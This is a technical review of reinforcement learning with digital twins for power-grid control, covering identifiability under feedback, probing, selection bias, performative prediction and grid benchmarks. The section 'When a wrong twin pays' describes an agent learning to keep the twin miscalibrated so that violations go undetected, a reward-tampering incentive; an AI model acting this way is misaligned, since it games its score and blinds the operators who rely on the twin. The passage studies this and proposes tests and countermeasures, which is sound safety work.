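Suppose engineers fit a twin of the form x′ = ax + bu without knowing a or b. Their records come from operation under a regulator that sets u = −0.8x, and show only that deviations shrink to 0.6 of their size at each step. Every pair with a − 0.8b = 0.6 fits these records, including a = 0.7 and b = 0.125. More data would make the estimate of 0.6 more precise but would never separate a from b. *Identification of Processes in Closed Loop* (Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström, 1976) uses examples of this kind to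 show how feedback can make parameters unidentifiable, and notes that knowing the regulator's setting doesn't help. Knowing a in advance would help, because the factor 0.6 would then determine b.

The wrong twin predicts perfectly as long as the policy stays the same, but an agent that trains on it will look for a better policy. If control effort is not penalized, the best gain on this twin is 5.6, which removes the deviation in one step because 0.7 − 0.125 × 5.6 = 0. On the real system, the same gain multiplies the deviation by 1.0 − 0.5 × 5.6 = −1.8 at each step. A deviation of 1 becomes −1.8, then 3.2, −5.8 and 10.5, and the swings keep growing.

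Engineers cannot detect this from the twin's record of accuracy. Gustavsson and colleagues add that engineers cannot in general establish after an experiment that the parameters were identifiable, because identifiability depends on the system's true order, which they would have to know beforehand. The order is roughly how many past values influence the next one.

*BLISS* (2026) gives the exact condition for recovering the parameters of a linear system whose states are all measured. When the recorded states and inputs are written side by side as columns, no column can be a linear combination of the others. Engineers call data that meet this condition persistently exciting. The data in the example fail it because the input column is always −0.8 times the state column.

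Some kinds of feedback meet this condition. Gustavsson and colleagues show that standard methods give correct estimates in a number of feedback cases. A more complicated controller helps, for instance one that also reacts to older measurements. *Closed Loop Load Model Identification Using Small Disturbance Data* (2019), which estimates models of electricity demand, relies on feedback of sufficiently high order for this reason. It also warns that the estimates will be biased unless engineers model the random disturbances separately and correctly. *Robust adaptive model predictive control with persistent excitation conditions* (2022) shows that random disturbances can provide enough excitation even under linear feedback, given a known model structure and some mild assumptions. The disturbances cannot do so in the voltage example, because u follows x exactly however w moves x.

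As an agent gets better at control, the data it produces may become less useful for the twin. According to *Statistical Learning Theory for Control* (2022), in the standard linear problem the error in the estimated parameters grows without bound as the policy approaches the optimal one. *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers* (2026) describes the same problem for a near-optimal policy and restores identifiability by adding a probing term.

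### Probing and its price

A probing action is one that engineers or the agent take partly to make the data more informative. In the example, the regulator can add a small random amount p to its correction, so that u = −0.8x + p. The real system then follows

x′ = 0.6x + 0.5p + w

while the wrong twin predicts 0.125p for the middle term. Engineers know p, so they can measure its effect. They find b = 0.5, and a = 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.0 follows.

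They can also alternate between two gains, a remedy Gustavsson and colleagues suggest. Changing the gain from 0.8 to 0.6 raises the real factor from 0.6 to 0.7, while the wrong twin predicts a rise only to 0.625. The two observed factors give two equations for two unknowns, and Pelckmans (2010) shows in lecture slides that the solution is unique whenever the gains differ. The regulator stays in operation throughout, which matters because safety or production often rules out removing it for a test, as Gustavsson and colleagues point out.

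Estimating b with small probes takes a long time. If the disturbance w has a standard deviation of 1 and the probe a standard deviation of s, the standard error of b after N steps is about 1/(s√N). Reducing this error to 0.05 takes 40,000 steps with s = 0.1, or 139 days at five minutes a step. With s = 0.5 it takes 1,600 steps, or less than six days.

The stronger probe raises the variance of the voltage deviation by only 6 per cent, but violations depend on extreme deviations. If the disturbances are normally distributed and the safety limit is a deviation of 5, which is four standard deviations without probing, probing at this strength all year would raise the expected number of steps outside the limit from about 7 to 11.

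A safety filter doesn't resolve this conflict if it uses the twin that the probe is meant to correct. Suppose the voltage can safely move by 1 more. Using the twin's value of b = 0.125, the filter would allow a probe of 8, which would actually move the voltage by 4. Engineers first need a bound on b from another source, such as the physics of the equipment. If they can rule out values above 1, a probe of up to 1 is safe, even though they don't yet know its exact effect.

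*Task-Optimal Exploration in Linear Dynamical Systems* (2021) shows that designed exploration can reduce the loss from a poorly chosen controller far faster than random noise applied equally in all directions. The designed exploration focuses on the parameters that affect the choice of controller.

Feldbaum originated the general theory of this trade-off, called dual control. A dual controller values an action both for its immediate effect and for the information it will provide, so the optimal decision may reduce performance now to allow better decisions later. An exact solution has to track uncertainty about the model as well as the state of the system, which is feasible only for small problems. *Reinforcement Twinning via Twin-Calibrated Bayesian Policy Search and Replay-Driven Identification* (Mendez, Schena and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler arrangement that reserves some episodes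 for probing.

How much of this cost is unavoidable? Liu (2026), in *Controller Identifiability*, answers the question for linear systems close to a known model. He measures regret, the expected extra cost over T steps compared with a controller that knows the true system, in the worst case among those nearby systems. What matters is whether the model changes that optimal feedback hides would alter the best controller:

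- If they would, regret grows in proportion to √T, and no policy can avoid this.
- If they wouldn't, engineers don't need to detect them, and regret can grow as slowly as log T.
- If the best controller doesn't change, to first order, with any of the unknown parameters, regret stays bounded.

The voltage system with both a and b unknown falls under the √T case. Going from 10,000 steps to a million multiplies √T by ten but log T by only 1.5. Liu's model has no safety limits, and adding them could only narrow the choice of probes.

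### Searching a twin selects its errors

A twin can be right on average and still overrate the policy that an agent chooses with it. Suppose an agent compares 100 policies that would all earn the same reward on the physical system. The twin's estimate for each policy contains an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5. The agent picks the policy with the highest estimate. The largest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution is about 2.51 on average, so the apparent winner is overrated by 2.51 × 5, or about 12.5. The error grows with the number of policies compared:

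| Policies compared | Average overrating of the winner |
|---|---|
| 10 | 7.7 |
| 100 | 12.5 |
| 1,000 | 16.2 |
| 10,000 | 19.3 |

The same effect applies to safety. An agent that looks for high reward under a cost limit will favour policies whose cost the twin underestimates.

In practice policies differ in quality, which makes the search worthwhile. If their true values also have a standard deviation of 5, the policy with the highest estimate out of 100 will on average appear 17.7 better than the mean, and half of that difference is real. If the true values have a standard deviation of only 1, the selected policy is on average 0.5 better than the mean, and its estimate is 12.3 too high. Late in training, when the remaining candidates are all good and similar, further search may therefore select mostly for estimation errors.

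Similar policies also tend to share errors, which reduces the effect. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.75, the overrating in the 100-policy example falls from 12.5 to 6.3. But a learning algorithm may go through far more than 100 policies, and it moves towards high estimates at every update.

One remedy is pessimism, which SPiDR also uses: engineers lower a policy's score according to how uncertain the twin's estimate is. If the uncertainty is the same for every policy, this reduces the forecast's upward bias without changing which policy wins. Suppose all 100 policies are still equally good, but 50 resemble the baseline and have errors with a standard deviation of 1, while the other 50 are unfamiliar and have errors with a standard deviation of 10. If engineers subtract two standard deviations from each estimate, an unfamiliar policy still wins in about two cases out of three.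 If they subtract three, it wins in fewer than one in ten. The penalty therefore has to increase with the number of policies searched.

Zheng, Xie and colleagues (2025) combine pessimism with calibration in *Digital Twin Calibration with Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They designed their method for manufacturing biological medicines, where engineers often have data from no more than 10 to 20 experiments. It calculates how much the uncertainty in the twin's parameters could affect the total reward. During training, the method penalizes the agent for actions with high uncertainty. But when engineers choose the next experiment on the physical system, they pick the one with the highest uncertainty. This avoids the main drawback of pure pessimism, which is that the agent stays away from unfamiliar actions and so never produces the data that would show them to be good.

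In simulated manufacturing processes with up to 40 unknown parameters, the method outperformed one based on Gaussian processes. Zheng and colleagues also proved that the policy converges to the best one for the physical system. The proof assumes that the twin uses the right equations and lacks only the right parameter values, so it doesn't cover discrepancy, the error that remains even with the best values. It also assumes that the parameter estimates converge to the true values, which feedback prevented in the voltage example. On a power grid, the most uncertain action may also be unsafe to try.

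Engineers can deal with selection more directly by choosing a policy with one set of estimates and judging it with another whose errors are independent of the first set's. In the 100-policy example, the winner's new estimate is right on average. Running the same twin again with different weather doesn't make the errors independent, because the errors in the twin's parameters stay the same. The new evidence has to come from the physical system, or at least from a model with different faults.

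Dejavu evaluates candidates on real data in this way, which is why its tests take so long. Engineers lose part of the benefit if they use the fresh results for another round of selection. If ten finalists are equally good, picking the one with the best new score overrates it by about 1.5 standard deviations of the error in the new scores.

### Responses by people and markets

Even an accurate twin can become wrong because people respond to decisions based on it. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. In their framework, putting a model with parameters θ into use produces data with a distribution D(θ). Engineers usually respond to a change in the data by retraining:

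θₜ₊₁ = the model with the lowest expected loss on data from D(θₜ)

A model is performatively stable if it is the best model for the data that its own use produces, so retraining it on that data returns the same model.

An invented demand-response programme shows how this can succeed or fail. Each day an operator forecasts evening demand and sets a higher price when the forecast is higher. Customers respond to the price, and actual demand is

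demand = 800 − k × (forecast − 700) megawatts

where k is the number of megawatts customers cut for each extra megawatt in the forecast. The operator retrains by using today's demand as tomorrow's forecast.

| Day | Forecast (k = 0.5) | Demand (k = 0.5) | Forecast (k = 1.2) | Demand (k = 1.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 700 | 800 | 700 | 800 |
| 2 | 800 | 750 | 800 | 680 |
| 3 | 750 | 775 | 680 | 824 |
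| 4 | 775 | 763 | 824 | 651 |
| 5 | 763 | 769 | 651 | 859 |

With k = 0.5, the forecast settles at the stable point of 767 megawatts. With k = 1.2, there is a stable point at 745 megawatts, but each day's forecast lands further from it than the previous day's, and on the opposite side.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ/β

Here ε is the most that the data distribution can shift for each unit of change in the model. The constant γ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around its minimum, and β how fast its slope can change with the model or the data. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. For squared error γ/β is 1, and in the example ε is k, so the theorem covers k = 0.5 but not 1.2. If any one of the assumptions fails, there are cases where retraining never converges. In another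 example, the outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least one half and 1 otherwise. No stable point exists, and retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever. Appliances that all switch off at the same price could produce a similar jump.

Power engineers had already found the same kind of instability in electricity markets. Roozbehani, Dahleh and Mitter (2011), in *Volatility of Power Grids under Real-Time Pricing*, model an operator that expects demand to match the previous interval's and charges consumers the cost of supplying the last unit of that demand. They prove that prices settle if demand is always less elastic than supply, meaning that a 1 per cent change in price changes consumption by a smaller percentage than production. As the ratio of demand elasticity to supply elasticity rises, prices become more volatile and can become unstable. Batteries and automated appliances make demand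 more elastic and so increase this risk. The model leaves out limits on lines and generators.

Engineers can make retraining converge by adding a penalty on large predictions. Hardt (2026) proves in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* that this works even under strong feedback, provided some component of the outcome doesn't depend on the model. With a penalty of δ times the squared forecast, the k = 1.2 example converges for any δ above 0.2. But the penalty distorts the forecast. With δ = 0.5, the forecast settles at 607 megawatts, while customers use 911 at the resulting low price.

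Hardt shows that two rounds of retraining are enough to measure the feedback and correct the distortion. In the example, the forecast rises by 100 megawatts and then falls by 120, so the feedback coefficient, the ratio of the second change to the first, is −1.2. The operator can use this coefficient to calculate the stable forecast of 745 megawatts and adopt it at once. Hardt notes that two rounds no longer isolate the feedback if the weather or customers' response changes from one round to the next.

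The operator could also move the forecast only halfway towards each day's demand. In the example, each day's error is then one tenth of the previous day's, with the sign reversed, and the forecast soon reaches 745. However, the forecast also reacts more slowly to real changes. If customers didn't respond to the forecast at all, the next day's forecast would still miss half of any lasting shift in demand.

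### Why a stable policy need not be the best

A policy that acts over many steps can change how the system responds to later actions. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) extends the framework to this case. A policy π is stable if no other policy would receive more reward in the environment that π produces. It is optimal if it receives the most reward when each policy is evaluated in the environment that policy produces. The paper gives a small example in which the stable and optimal policies differ.

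Their example can describe an operator who meets each evening peak either by asking customers to cut their use or by paying a power station. Let θ be the share of evenings on which the operator pays the power station. The reward is 0.5 + 0.2θ for asking customers, who respond better when asked less often, and 0.5 − 0.2θ for paying the power station. An operator who always asks customers earns 0.5 per evening, and this policy is stable because the power station would earn no more at θ = 0. But using the power station on a quarter of evenings earns more, 0.25 × 0.45 + 0.75 × 0.55 = 0.525. Retraining on data collected under this better policy would abandon it, because the data show 0.55 for asking customers and 0.45 for the power station, and a learner that treats these figures as fixed will always ask customers.

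The stable and optimal models differ little if the environment responds only weakly. For prediction, Perdomo and colleagues prove that they lie within 2Lε/γ of each other, where L is the most the loss can change per unit of change in the data.

The convergence guarantee for reinforcement learning is much harder to satisfy. Mandal and colleagues add a penalty that encourages the agent to spread its time evenly over states and actions. They prove that retraining converges if the weight of the penalty exceeds

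12 × S^(3/2) × (2ε_r + 5Sε_p) / (1 − γ)⁴

where S is the number of states, γ is now the discount factor, and ε_r and ε_p measure how strongly rewards and transitions respond to the policy. With 10 states, γ = 0.99, ε_r = 0 and ε_p = 0.001, the weight has to exceed 1.9 billion. If each step's reward is at most 1, the total reward is at most 100, so the agent would practically ignore it. The condition is sufficient and may not be necessary, but it offers a grid operator little assurance.

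Physical control systems have a similar theory. *Performative Control for Linear Dynamical Systems* (Cai, Han and Cao, 2024) studies linear systems whose dynamics respond to the controller. For a strongly stable system, a stable controller exists if the sum of the responses over all time steps is small enough. For an unstable system, the paper's condition also requires weaker responses at earlier steps, because early changes have longer to grow.

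Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, give the first method proved to reach an approximately optimal policy with a polynomial amount of computation. The method tries slightly different policies, observes the results after the environment has responded to each, and estimates which direction improves the reward. The proof requires that the environment respond smoothly to changes in policy and that a penalty be strong enough to outweigh this response. It also assumes that every policy visits every state with at least some minimum frequency. In a grid model that includes blackouts, this assumption would exclude policies that avoid blackouts entirely, which are the ones operators want.

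Trying policies on real customers also takes time, because data from the first weeks of a new tariff may mostly reflect habits formed under the old one. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (2024) covers environments that depend partly on their own previous condition. One of the methods it analyses keeps each policy in use for several rounds before retraining.

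When an operator sets only prices, it can learn directly from customers' responses. Khezeli and Bitar (2016), in *Risk-Sensitive Learning and Pricing for Demand Response*, consider a utility that pays customers to reduce their use but doesn't know how they will respond to the price. Their pricing policy must give up some payoff to learn the demand curve, and they prove that the expected loss over T days grows no faster than √T × log T. *Learning to Price Electricity for Optimal Demand Response* (2026) updates a day-ahead price rule from the observed gap between average consumption and renewable supply, without observing households' preferences. These methods measure the response that ordinary retraining ignores, but they require testing prices on real customers.

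### When a wrong twin pays

The last mechanism operates only when engineers compute the agent's reward from the twin. They have to do this if they reward the agent for meeting the N-1 criterion, because nobody can measure compliance directly.

Suppose two policies each leave the grid short of N-1 ten times a month, but the twin detects only two of these cases because its parameters for one line are wrong. The agent loses one point for each case detected. One policy keeps the line in service at peak times, and the measurements allow engineers to correct the twin after the first month. The other opens the line at peak times, so the error remains, and the agent loses one extra point a month.

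| Policy | Points lost in month 1 | Points lost in each later month | Points lost in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the line in service | 2 | 10 | 112 |
| Opens the line at peak times | 3 | 3 | 36 |

An agent trained on monthly scores would keep the line in service, but one trained on yearly scores would learn to open it. The second agent needs no concept of a twin or of deception to learn this, because trial and error favours whatever raises the score. AI safety researchers use the term reward tampering for the wider problem of agents interfering with the process that determines their reward.

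Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, study algorithms that change the distribution of their own inputs. Their main example is a recommender system, which can score better by changing its users' preferences or by driving some users away. They found that a change in the learning algorithm can reveal a previously hidden incentive. One such change is adding meta-learning, in which an outer process adjusts how the learner learns. In the grid example, an agent with a one-month horizon has no reason to open the line. But if engineers tune its training settings by comparing yearly scores, they may end up choosing settings that produce agents that open it.

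Krueger and colleagues built simple "unit tests" for such incentives. Meta-learning and Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, both sometimes failed the tests but passed with the team's countermeasure. The researchers also demonstrated the effect in a toy model of content recommendation. These results are evidence that learning algorithms can exploit such an incentive, but little can be inferred from them about how often it would arise with a real twin.

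The argument holds only if the reward depends on the twin's errors, the agent's actions affect calibration, and training or selection covers a period long enough for a correction to lower the score. Training entirely on a frozen twin doesn't meet the last condition, because no correction happens during training. The incentive could return if engineers repeatedly deploy policies, recalibrate the twin, and keep whichever training method has the best long-run score.

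A poorly calibrated line does not prove that the agent has a bad incentive, since its policy may leave the line open for good reasons. A better test would be to give the agent an action that carries a small reward penalty and whose only other effect is to prevent a correction to the twin. Engineers could check whether the agent takes this action more often when its reward comes from the twin than when it comes from independent measurements.

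Engineers can keep calibration outside the agent's objective by having a separate program fit the twin to measurements, with prediction error as its only criterion, and by giving the agent no access to the twin's parameters. They can also base rewards on direct measurements where these exist, and recalculate old scores after they correct the twin. This removes the agent's direct influence on calibration, but the agent still affects which measurements exist. In the example, even a perfect calibration program would get no data about the line at peak times as long as the line stayed open. Engineers would have to schedule probing themselves and make sure the agent can't cancel it.

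Ending the agent's horizon before the next recalibration would remove its incentive to prevent a correction, as long as engineers don't select agents by their long-run scores. But the agent would then also ignore real long-term effects, such as customers responding less the more often the operator asks them to cut their use.

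## Experiments in simulated power grids

In a simulated grid, researchers can let an agent cause thousands of blackouts and count them. They usually train and test the agent on the same model, so the results measure how well it has learned to operate that model. A few experiments also test how an agent performs after learning from an inaccurate model.

### Grid2Op and its contests

Grid2Op simulates a power grid in five-minute steps, using synthetic records of demand and generation. *MARL2Grid-TR* (Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues, 2026) describes the order of events in each step. First, random faults, such as storm damage, disconnect lines. The agent then acts, any scheduled maintenance takes place, and the program solves the alternating-current equations to find the new flows. If part of the grid has become separated or demand exceeds supply, the grid has collapsed and the episode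 ends. Otherwise the program updates its overload counters and disconnects lines that have exceeded their limit for too long. An agent can also simulate an action before taking it. According to Grid2Op's *Available environments*, the version of the grid prepared for 2023 allows this up to 12 steps ahead, or one hour, using forecasts of demand and generation.

RTE launched the Learning to Run a Power Network contests (L2RPN) in 2019 and has used Grid2Op as their test world. The grids became larger and the disturbances harder:

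| Contest | Substations | What the agent had to handle |
|---|---|---|
| WCCI 2020 | 36 | maintenance |
| NeurIPS 2020, first track | 36 | maintenance and a simulated attacker that disconnects lines |
| NeurIPS 2020, second track | 118 | maintenance, with training data from five slightly different sources |
| ICAPS 2021 | 36 | maintenance and the attacker |
| WCCI 2022 | 118 | maintenance, the attacker and batteries |
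| Paris Region 2023 | 118 | the above, with a possible French energy mix for 2035 and up to three attacks at once |

The contests are weak evidence about which methods work best. Marchesini and colleagues point out that each contest used different records of demand and generation. Entrants also chose their own inputs and reduced the possible actions to a small set, often without explaining how. Many combined a learned policy with hand-written rules, which makes it hard to tell how much the learning contributed.

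### Learning agents against simple rules

*RL2Grid* replaces these incompatible tests with a common set. The March 2025 version has 39 tasks on variants of three grids, with 14, 36 and 118 substations. In 32 tasks, the agent switches lines and rearranges substations. In the other seven, it changes the output of power stations and any batteries.

Each switching task also comes in two versions with a safety limit. The first forbids any failure to meet demand and any splitting of the grid. The second caps the total number of overloads, and of disconnections caused by overloads, in an episode. Neither version limits voltage, so an agent can comply with both and still leave the voltage range that European rules require.

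The main score is survival, the share of a 28-day episode that passes before the grid collapses. The table gives average survival for proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common learning algorithm that keeps each change to the policy small. The idle rule leaves the grid alone while every line is below 95 per cent of its limit and lets the agent act only when a line exceeds that level. The restoring rule also returns substations to their original layout, one at a time, during calm periods.

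| Grid | PPO alone | PPO with idle rule | PPO with restoring rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 substations | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| 36 substations, maintenance and random outages | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| 118 substations, maintenance | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| 118 substations, maintenance, random outages and batteries | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.28 |

Even the 0.99 would be unacceptable to an operator, because it corresponds to one collapse every fifty months if collapses come halfway through the month on average. On the larger grids, none of the three algorithms the team tried on switching got past 0.29, or about eight days. More computing might improve these figures, because the team stopped all training after 48 hours.

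These were also the easiest versions of the tasks, with 50 actions to choose from. The hardest versions of the 118-substation tasks have more than 72,000. To make the shorter lists, the team simulated randomly chosen actions for 72 hours on a computer cluster and kept those under which the grid lasted longest. The agents thus chose from actions that had done well in the same simulator used to test the agents. An operator would have to make such a list with a digital twin, and could leave out good actions or keep bad ones if the twin was inaccurate.

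Adding a safety limit made the results worse. A Lagrangian version of PPO, which penalizes violations, performed poorly even on the smallest grid and had more severe overloads than agents trained without a limit. Marchesini and colleagues suspect that the algorithm had trouble learning the task at all once the penalties were in place.

*MARL2Grid-TR* divides each grid among several agents, because real grids have several control areas. The paper also measures how long the grid lasts under two simple rules, one that never acts and one that only reconnects lines. It evaluates the trained policies on two years of test data. The table gives survival as a share of four weeks for the 14-substation grid and of one week for the 118-substation grid.

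| Controller | Switching, 14 substations | Changing generation, 118 substations |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| Only reconnects lines | – | 0.34 |
| PPO, one agent for the whole grid | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| MAPPO, a version of PPO for several agents | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| MASAC, another method for several agents | – | 0.25 |
| QPLEX, a form of Q-learning for several agents | 0.04 | – |
| MAPPO with a limit on unmet demand and splits | 0.19 | – |
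| MAPPO with a limit on overloads | 0.04 | – |

On the small grid, four of the seven trained controllers the team tested, counting two limited versions of single-agent PPO, made the grid collapse sooner than it did with no controller. Learning helped when the task was to change generation. PPO kept the larger grid running for an average of 4.7 days of the week, compared with 2.4 days for a rule that reconnects lines. That rule is the right comparison because the learning agents in this task also had it built in. When MAPPO had to run the 118-substation grid by switching, the grid lasted only a few steps.

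The idle rule, which lets agents act only in an emergency, helped a single agent in *RL2Grid* but cut the survival of agents sharing the 14-substation grid to about 0.20 during training. Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues explain that these agents must discover sequences of switching actions that work together across areas, and the rule gives them few chances to try any. A rule that makes exploration safer can therefore leave an agent less able to cope when it has to act.

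The versions with limits came closer to meeting those limits than to keeping the grid running. This may be partly because the benchmark ends an episode when the grid collapses, so no further overloads are counted. Suppose an agent causes two overloads a day and the limit is 30 in four weeks. The agent breaks the limit with 56 overloads if the grid survives, but meets it with 20 if the grid collapses on day ten. Since an agent can meet a limit on overloads even when the grid blacks out, researchers need to report survival and violations together.

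### A safety filter tested in the simulator it relies on

In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, Malik (2026) tests a filter that simulates each proposed action one step ahead and rejects it if any line in the simulation exceeds 98 per cent of its limit. After a rejection, the controller does nothing for that step according to the appendix, whereas the main text describes a search for a similar but safe action.

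Malik trained the policies on the 14-substation grid and stopped every test episode after 200 steps, or 16 hours and 40 minutes. The second and third tests also included a two-level controller. Its learned policy chooses a general switching goal, and a lower layer carries it out.

| Test | Controller | Average steps survived | Average peak loading ρ | Average rejections per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
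| Normal operation, 30 episodes | learned policy | 164.3 | 0.92 | – |
| | learned policy with filter | 187.6 | 0.89 | – |
| | "random safe" policy | 102.1 | 0.96 | – |
| Forced line outage, 20 episodes | learned policy | 50.35 | 1.21 | 0 |
| | learned policy with filter | 158.0 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| | two-level controller with filter | 200.0 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Larger grid, no retraining | learned policy | 200.0 | 0.88 | 0 |
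| | filter only | 200.0 | 0.91 | 18.8 |
| | two-level controller | 200.0 | 0.98 | 0 |
| | two-level controller with filter | 200.0 | 0.87 | 12.4 |

The gain in normal operation is small for a sample of this size. The averages could result from as few as six early collapses in 30 episodes without the filter and two with it. Malik gives no measure of spread, and a difference of four episodes could easily be chance.

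It is also unclear how much the filter added beyond making the agent do less. The appendix lists only two kinds of action, doing nothing and disconnecting a single line, so every intervention by the agent removes capacity. In *MARL2Grid-TR*, a 14-substation grid with no controller lasted about 1,450 steps on average, even with maintenance outages. The two set-ups differ, but this is some evidence that the agent's own switching caused many of the early collapses in Malik's test. Malik did not include a controller that never acts, which would have been an informative comparison.

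The benefit is clearer in the outage test, where the filter tripled the policy's survival. Malik calls safety in this design an invariant, meaning a condition that always holds, yet the average peak loading with the filter was 1.14. A filter can reject a harmful action, but if the line outage itself causes an overload and the fallback is to do nothing, the overload remains. In the theory of safety filters, the fallback must lead to a safe condition, and doing nothing after an outage doesn't always do so.

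The two-level controller survived all 20 outages with about five rejections by the filter in total. Most of its success must therefore come from the policy or its list of goals, but Malik did not test it under outages without the filter. With only 20 outages, the true collapse rate could still be as high as one in seven, at 95 per cent confidence.

On the larger grid, every controller reached the 200-step cap, including the plain learned policy, so the test doesn't support the paper's conclusion that plain policies are inadequate there. The paper's averages come from only five episodes by default. Its descriptions of the grid are also inconsistent, giving 59 lines in one place and 118 buses (connection points) in another. Grid2Op's documentation lists 36 substations, 59 lines and 37 loads for the grid Malik names, which is a section of the 118-substation grid. The "large" in its name refers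 to the amount of data. The transfer was to a grid with two and a half times as many substations as the original. The paper also still contains an instruction to replace two of its figures, another sign that its details need checking.

The most serious weakness is that the filter makes its predictions with the same simulator used to test it. Its demand forecast may be wrong, but its lines, limits and equations exactly match those of the test grid, so there is no reality gap in the grid model. On a real grid, a 98 per cent threshold would leave room for the filter to underestimate a line's loading by only 2 per cent. Malik acknowledges that deployment would need fast, reliable substitute models or cautious approximations. Researchers could easily test the effect of model error by giving the filter a copy of the grid with altered line properties and measuring how much survival falls.

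The AI4REALNET project has prepared a variant of the same 36-substation grid that alters what the agent observes, by default with random noise. This tests how the agent handles errors in the twin's state, but not errors in how the twin responds, because the grid behind the noisy readings stays the same.

### Training on a wrong model

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Implementing Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Grid Voltage Control in Real-World Power Systems*, did introduce such errors. The team included engineers from ISO New England, which operates the grid in six US states. Their agents adjust equipment to return voltages to between 0.95 and 1.05 times the nominal value.

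To test the effect of model errors, the team trained agents on faulty models of two standard grids, with 14 and 200 buses, and then ran them on the correct models. The errors were in impedance, a line's opposition to alternating current. The team compared four conditions: no error, an error of 8 per cent on one line, an error of 20 per cent on one line, and random errors of up to 20 per cent in either direction on every line. Each condition had 10,000 training episodes and 5,000 test episodes, with five repetitions. On the 200-bus grid, the agents still corrected the voltages almost as well as possible, usually with a single adjustment. When the team also rewarded low energy losses, the model errors affected the losses more than the voltages.

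The width of the permitted band helps explain why. Suppose an agent tries to raise a voltage from 0.93 to 1.00, and the grid responds 20 per cent more or less strongly than the model did. The voltage ends up between 0.986 and 1.014, well within the band. The agent also sees the result and can adjust again. An agent that relieves an overload by loading another line to 98 per cent of its limit has far less room for error, so the result for voltage doesn't apply to switching.

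The errors in this experiment were also mild. Calibration could in principle correct the affected parameters, and random errors on many lines partly cancel out. The equations, equipment list and measurements were all correct. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about discrepancy.

The team used ISO New England's network model to test whether an agent can still correct voltages when lines are lost. They merged the model's roughly 21,000 buses into about 1,200 buses with 3,400 branches. They trained the agent with 20 selected outages of one or two components, then tested it on ten new outages in 5,000 scenarios, and it corrected the voltages in one step every time.

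This is good evidence that the agent can generalise to outages it has not encountered. But 30 outages are a small part of what the N-1 criterion covers on a grid with 3,400 branches, and there are nearly 5.8 million possible pairs of branch outages. Apart from the outages, the agent also trained and ran on the same grid model. "Real-world" in the title refers to the origin of that model. Shi and colleagues overstate the results when they say they prove the agents suitable for managing real grids.

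In *LLM-Based Hierarchical Coordinated Control with Continuation-Aware Policy Learning* (August 2026), He, Gao and colleagues tested discrepancy more sharply by training policies in fast, simplified simulators and evaluating them without further training in more realistic ones. In one task, the policies ran a virtual power plant, a group of solar panels, batteries, electric cars and air-conditioning systems that an operator manages as one unit. The fast model connects everything at a single point, while the realistic one adds the local network with its losses, voltage changes and limits. In the other task, they controlled eight motorway-style ramps in Changchun, China, first in a model of traffic flow and then in one that simulates individual vehicles.

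| Policy | Plant cost, fast | Plant cost, realistic | Traffic served, fast | Traffic served, realistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct reinforcement learning | 33,785 | 37,816 | **17,439** | 15,679 |
| Two-level reinforcement learning | **30,685** | 33,515 | 17,044 | 16,132 |
| Untrained language model | 34,025 | 36,876 | 16,313 | 15,271 |
| Trained language model | 30,942 | **32,679** | 17,286 | **16,625** |

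Lower cost and higher traffic are better, and bold marks the best result in each column. Every policy did worse in the realistic simulator, and the best policy changed in both tasks. An engineer who chose the traffic policy by its score in the fast simulator would have picked direct reinforcement learning and served 5.7 per cent less traffic than with the best policy. Choosing the plant policy the same way would have raised costs by 2.6 per cent. In the realistic plant simulator, direct reinforcement learning cost 10.7 per cent more than a conventional optimiser with fixed settings.

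The change of winner fits the theory that searching a model selects for the model's errors. Direct reinforcement learning chooses every physical action, so it has the most freedom to fit the details of the fast simulator. The other policies choose among a few operating modes and leave the exact actions to a conventional controller. He and colleagues suggest that these higher-level decisions depend less on fine details. But freedom can't be the whole explanation, because the two-level policy chose from the same modes as the language models, and its cost in the plant task still rose by 9.2 per cent, more than theirs.

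The averages come from 300 test scenarios and five repetitions, a much firmer basis than Malik's. But the scores measure traffic and cost, and a policy that loses 6 per cent of its performance may lose a much larger share of its safety margin. The realistic simulators also only stand in for real systems, so the gap to a real plant or road could be larger or different in kind.

### Ways to limit exploration

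The filter and the idle rule restrict an agent from outside its policy, whereas masking changes the policy itself by setting the probability of invalid actions to zero before the agent chooses. If a policy gives three actions probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the first is invalid, the agent chooses between the other two with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4.

During training, masking has an advantage over a filter that replaces bad actions after the agent proposes them. Suppose an agent proposes to open a vital line, the filter substitutes doing nothing, and the grid stays up. If the learning algorithm credits that outcome to the proposal, the agent learns that opening the line is harmless. Its policy then depends on the filter more than a policy trained without one would. A masked agent never proposes the action, so it can't learn this false lesson, but it also learns nothing about the action.

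Some masks need no prediction because they apply whatever the state of the grid. For example, a line under maintenance can't be reconnected, and a breaker may have to wait before it can operate again. Masks that exclude actions because of the flows they would cause do need a prediction, which on a real grid would come from the twin. Short lists of allowed actions, such as those in *RL2Grid*, are in effect permanent masks, and may exclude the one action that would help in a rare emergency.

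Some filters use projection, which replaces an unsafe action with the nearest safe one. With these filters, engineers can start training with limits much stricter than the real ones and relax them gradually, so that the safety margin is widest when the agent knows least. But if engineers use the agent's record on the twin to decide when to relax the limits, a twin that makes the grid look safer than it is will lead them to relax the limits too early.

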